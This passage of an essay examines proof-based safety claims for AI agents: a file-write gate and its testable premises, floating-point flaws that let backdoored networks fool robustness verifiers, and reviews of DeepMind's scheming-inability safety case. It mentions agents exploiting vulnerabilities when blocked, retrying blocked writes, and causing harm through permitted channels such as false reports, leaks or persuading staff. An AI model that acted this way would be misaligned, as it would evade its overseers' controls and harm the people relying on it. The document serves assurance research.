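*On this computer, with the listed versions of the software and the agent's tools, no tool call by the agent changes a file outside `/work`.*

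The claim doesn't cover changes that people make at the agent's suggestion. The machine-checked proof supports the claim if A1 to A5 hold. A2 is now a little broader, because it assumes that none of the agent's tools can change a file without going through the gate.

| Premise | Test | Result that would defeat it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, definition of "inside" | Plant symbolic and hard links, and let someone who did not write the specification decide what should happen | An approved write changes a file outside `/work` | Kinds of link or path that nobody planted |
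| A2, no way round the gate | Give a skilled attacker the agent's account and tools, and record disk writes independently | A write appears without a matching approval | Routes the attacker had no time to find |
| A3, file-system model | Give the model and the operating system the same odd paths, and swap folders for links during writes | They disagree about which file changes | Rare timings and states |
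| A4, proof checker and compiler | Recheck the proof with a second kernel, and compare the compiled gate with its source on many inputs | A checker rejects the proof, or the outputs differ | Unknown soundness bugs, and compiler errors on other inputs |
| A5, hardware | Compare the processor with its documentation | An instruction gives a different result | Rare faults and physical attacks |
| Step from A1–A5 to the claim | Let the agent do real work for a week, and ask a challenger how the claim could fail while A1–A5 hold | A file outside `/work` changes although every premise is true | Other programs that act on files in `/work` only occasionally |

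The owner should set the doubts as if the system faced an attacker, even if nobody intends harm. Gekker and colleagues point to research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities when something blocked them. An agent that retries a blocked write in a hundred different ways may trigger a fault that ordinary users never would.

With invented doubts of 0.20 each for A1 and A2, 0.50 for A3, 0.02 each for A4 and A5, and 0.05 for the final step, the total is 0.99, so the proof guarantees almost no confidence before testing. If the owner runs every test except the one for A5 and all the results are clean, the total drops to about 0.53, of which A3 accounts for 0.33. This assumes the tests have the same chances of revealing a fault as in the earlier ranking. The owner could then make the shim check each opened file's actual location before writing to it. If this reduces A3's contribution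 to 0.05, the total is about 0.25, which guarantees 75% confidence in the claim.

A change of AI model invalidates less of the fragment than it does of most evidence about AI systems. The proof still applies because it never depended on the old model, and the comparisons of the gate with its source still apply too. If an AI agent carried out the attack on A2, the attack needs repeating with the new model, which may find a route that the old one missed. A2 also needs testing again if the agent is given a new tool, whichever model it uses.

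### Harms outside the claim

The agent can do a lot of damage without changing a file outside `/work`:

- It can delete or corrupt every document inside the folder.
- It can put false figures in a report that a manager relies on.
- It can write a program with a security flaw, which a colleague then installs.
- It can pass on confidential information in a message.
- It can persuade someone with more access to change a file for it.

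Moon and Varshney exclude similar harms from their guarantee. Whether a statement is truthful or manipulative depends on its meaning, but their policies cover only the type of action, its arguments and the state of the system.

Harm through a permitted channel can be severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from before AI agents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Both companies made the change through a channel meant for such changes. If `/work` were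 the folder from which a company sends updates to its customers, an agent could cause a similar accident even if the write gate worked perfectly.

### Is the world model adequate?

Proving that an agent's permitted actions are harmless would require a formal description of their consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using one in 2024, in an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. As with the gate, the guarantee is conditional, and the system's effects are acceptable if the world model is adequate and the specification is right.

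The gate's model of the file system is a tiny world model, and testers can compare it with a real computer thousands of times an hour. A model of how staff, customers or markets respond to an agent is much harder to test. Testers cannot repeat the same situation with one detail changed, or try out the disasters that the proof is meant to rule out. Accurate predictions about ordinary actions are also only weak evidence that the model will be accurate about unusual ones.

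An AI system that plans with the model makes this worse, because it may favour plans that the model gets wrong. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is harmful although the world model rates it as safe. A tester who tries 1,000 random plans has about a 99% chance of finding no such plan, while a planner that compares a million plans will encounter about ten. If the model leaves out the damage these plans do, they may look like the easiest way to reach the goal, so the planner may well choose one even if the tester found none.

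A supporter of the approach can reply that a world model only has to set limits that reality stays within, not predict everything. The delivery cart's minimum braking force is such a limit, and engineers can measure and monitor it. This is a good reply for machines whose physics people understand, and such a proof could support a useful claim about a cart or a robot arm in a closed workshop. But an agent that writes to people has no obvious equivalent of a minimum braking force. A model broad enough to include everything people might do in response would rule out almost every message.

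Writing the formal descriptions is another obstacle, and Moon and Varshney built their AI pipeline partly to deal with it. But making the descriptions easier to write doesn't make a world model adequate. An AI model also produced their empty record, which passed every automatic check.

### Neural-network proofs and rounding

People can prove some narrow properties of a neural network if it is small. The best-studied is robustness. An image classifier is robust at an image *x* if it gives the same answer for every image within a distance *ε* of *x*. One method uses the margin, the gap between the score of the winning answer and the score of a rival. If the margin changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the answer stays the same as long as

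*margin(x) > L·ε*

for every rival. A program that carries out this check is called a certifier.

Most such proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1 exactly and rounds it to 2^24. Calculating 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 instead gives 1. The result depends on the format and the order of operations, and neither appears in a proof about exact numbers.

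Two groups attacked this assumption in 2021. Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can make a verifier certify an image as safe when the network misclassifies a neighbouring one. They searched for images almost exactly *ε* away from the point where the network's classification changes. Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting numerical errors in the verifier's solver.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer setup. A few extra neurons perform a sum like the one above, and its result switches hidden behaviour on or off. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it handled one at a time. All ten configurations of well-known verifiers that the researchers tried missed the hidden behaviour in two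 of the networks, one sensitive to the number format and one to the order of addition. Comparing outputs across the eight setups tested would not have exposed the order-sensitive network either, because none of them triggered its hidden behaviour.

Rounding can also corrupt the certifier's own calculation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a very fragile network for which an older, unverified certifier calculated *L* = 0, which would mean that changing the input never changes the output. The new certifier, by Tobler and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof and calculates with exact fractions, and it correctly did not certify the network's output.

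However, its proof still assumed that the network itself calculates exactly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from this verified certifier. In three ordinarily trained networks, the search found them only at tiny distances, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, it found no certified test image with a neighbour that the network classified differently.

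Murray then altered the networks by adding a large constant in one layer and cancelling it in the next. This makes hardly any difference in exact arithmetic but magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently, which refuted the certificate. He refuted 204 and 370 certificates for two other altered networks. The assumption was therefore practically harmless for the ordinary networks but false for the altered ones, and the certifier could not distinguish between them.

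His solution adds a term to the check:

*margin(x) > L·ε + E*,

where *E* limits how much rounding can change the margin at *x* or anywhere within *ε* of it. The new certifier rejected every known false certificate. It takes milliseconds per image, and for most of the networks it costs little. On the digit classifier, the share of certified images fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. On a harder set of small colour photographs it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measuring the network at higher precision beforehand brought it back up to 32.95%.

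As of 2026, few verifiers account for rounding. Murray lists seven tools or families of tools that still assume exact arithmetic, including the widely used α,β-CROWN and Marabou. ERAN is the only other public tool he knows of that handles rounding for networks of this size, and its single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks in his comparison.

Rocq checked the theory behind Murray's certifier, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, so it needs tests too. Murray confirmed that the program's exact-arithmetic part gives the same results as the verified certifier on three networks. The main theory assumes standard rounding. Murray extends it to software that replaces extremely small numbers with zero, but Rocq has not checked that extension. With 16-bit numbers, which large AI models often use, the certifier approves nothing.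 Even if it could handle such a model, it would show only that small changes to an input don't change the answer, not that the answer is harmless.

### Safety cases from AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models have mostly not listed the assumptions behind their safety arguments. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, including whether a company states the assumptions that its assurance against loss of control depends on. Google DeepMind came closest on this criterion, with a score of 50%. The company acknowledges in its framework that such assurance, which can take the form of a safety case, needs assumptions, for example about what a model tends to do, but it does not spell them out for particular arguments. Ten companies scored 10% or less.

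These scores measure only what companies had published by December 2025. A company may have an internal list, but outsiders cannot test unpublished assumptions.

Google DeepMind has published a whole safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argues that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it both matched the best humans at stealth and understood its own situation. DeepMind uses tests as evidence that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. Six outside reviewers (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues) spent about four person-months examining the argument.

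The reviewers found that Google DeepMind's safety case does not define "severe harm". It also has no model of the system, so readers can't tell whether the claim covers only the language model or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind had identified several defeaters itself but did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers judged the tests moderate evidence that the model does badly on those tasks, and weak evidence that it lacks the dangerous abilities in real use.

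One premise is that people under normal supervision cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short argument by analogy for this, and they cited the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents as counterexamples. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would get past supervision, only that a single accepted change can cause enormous harm without stealth.

The review has its own bias, because Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, the method that the reviewers applied. The case's departures from that method's notation therefore deserve less weight than its missing definitions. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, so they held it to the stricter standard.

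Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that safety cases for frontier AI usually justify a finished model by showing that tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aviation or nuclear power, the case begins with a list of hazards and develops along with the design. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made along the way, and tests confirm those decisions. Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise published proposals and sketches, and they support their alternative with an illustrative argument, not a trial. Still, their criticism fits the document agent well. An owner who began by listing hazards would have noticed the risk of false reports and leaked messages before spending weeks on the gate, and might have given the agent fewer tools.

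### When a proved part carries weight

Supporters of proof around AI systems can point out that the claim about files is useful even if nobody understands the agent. It holds whether the agent is confused, hijacked or deceptive, as long as the premises are true. Those premises are about ordinary software and hardware, which people know how to test. The rest of the safety case can then focus on harms that don't require a forbidden write.

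Critics can answer that the remaining harms matter most, and that ruling them out depends on premises nobody can test well. Suppose the owner also needs the claim that the agent's permitted actions cause no severe harm, and has a doubt of 0.40 about it. Adding the doubt of 0.25 about files gives 0.65, which guarantees only 35% confidence that the agent is safe overall. Even a perfect gate would raise this to no more than 60%, so more tests of A1 to A5 would be a poor use of the owner's time.

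Which side is right depends on the system. If the document agent could no longer send messages, and a competent person checked every document before anyone used it, the doubt about permitted actions might fall to 0.10. The gate would then be the larger source of doubt, and testing its assumptions would be worthwhile again. The critics have the better argument for an agent with broad access to a company's systems, because most of what it can do is permitted, and neither the proof nor the tests of its assumptions cover the consequences of those actions.
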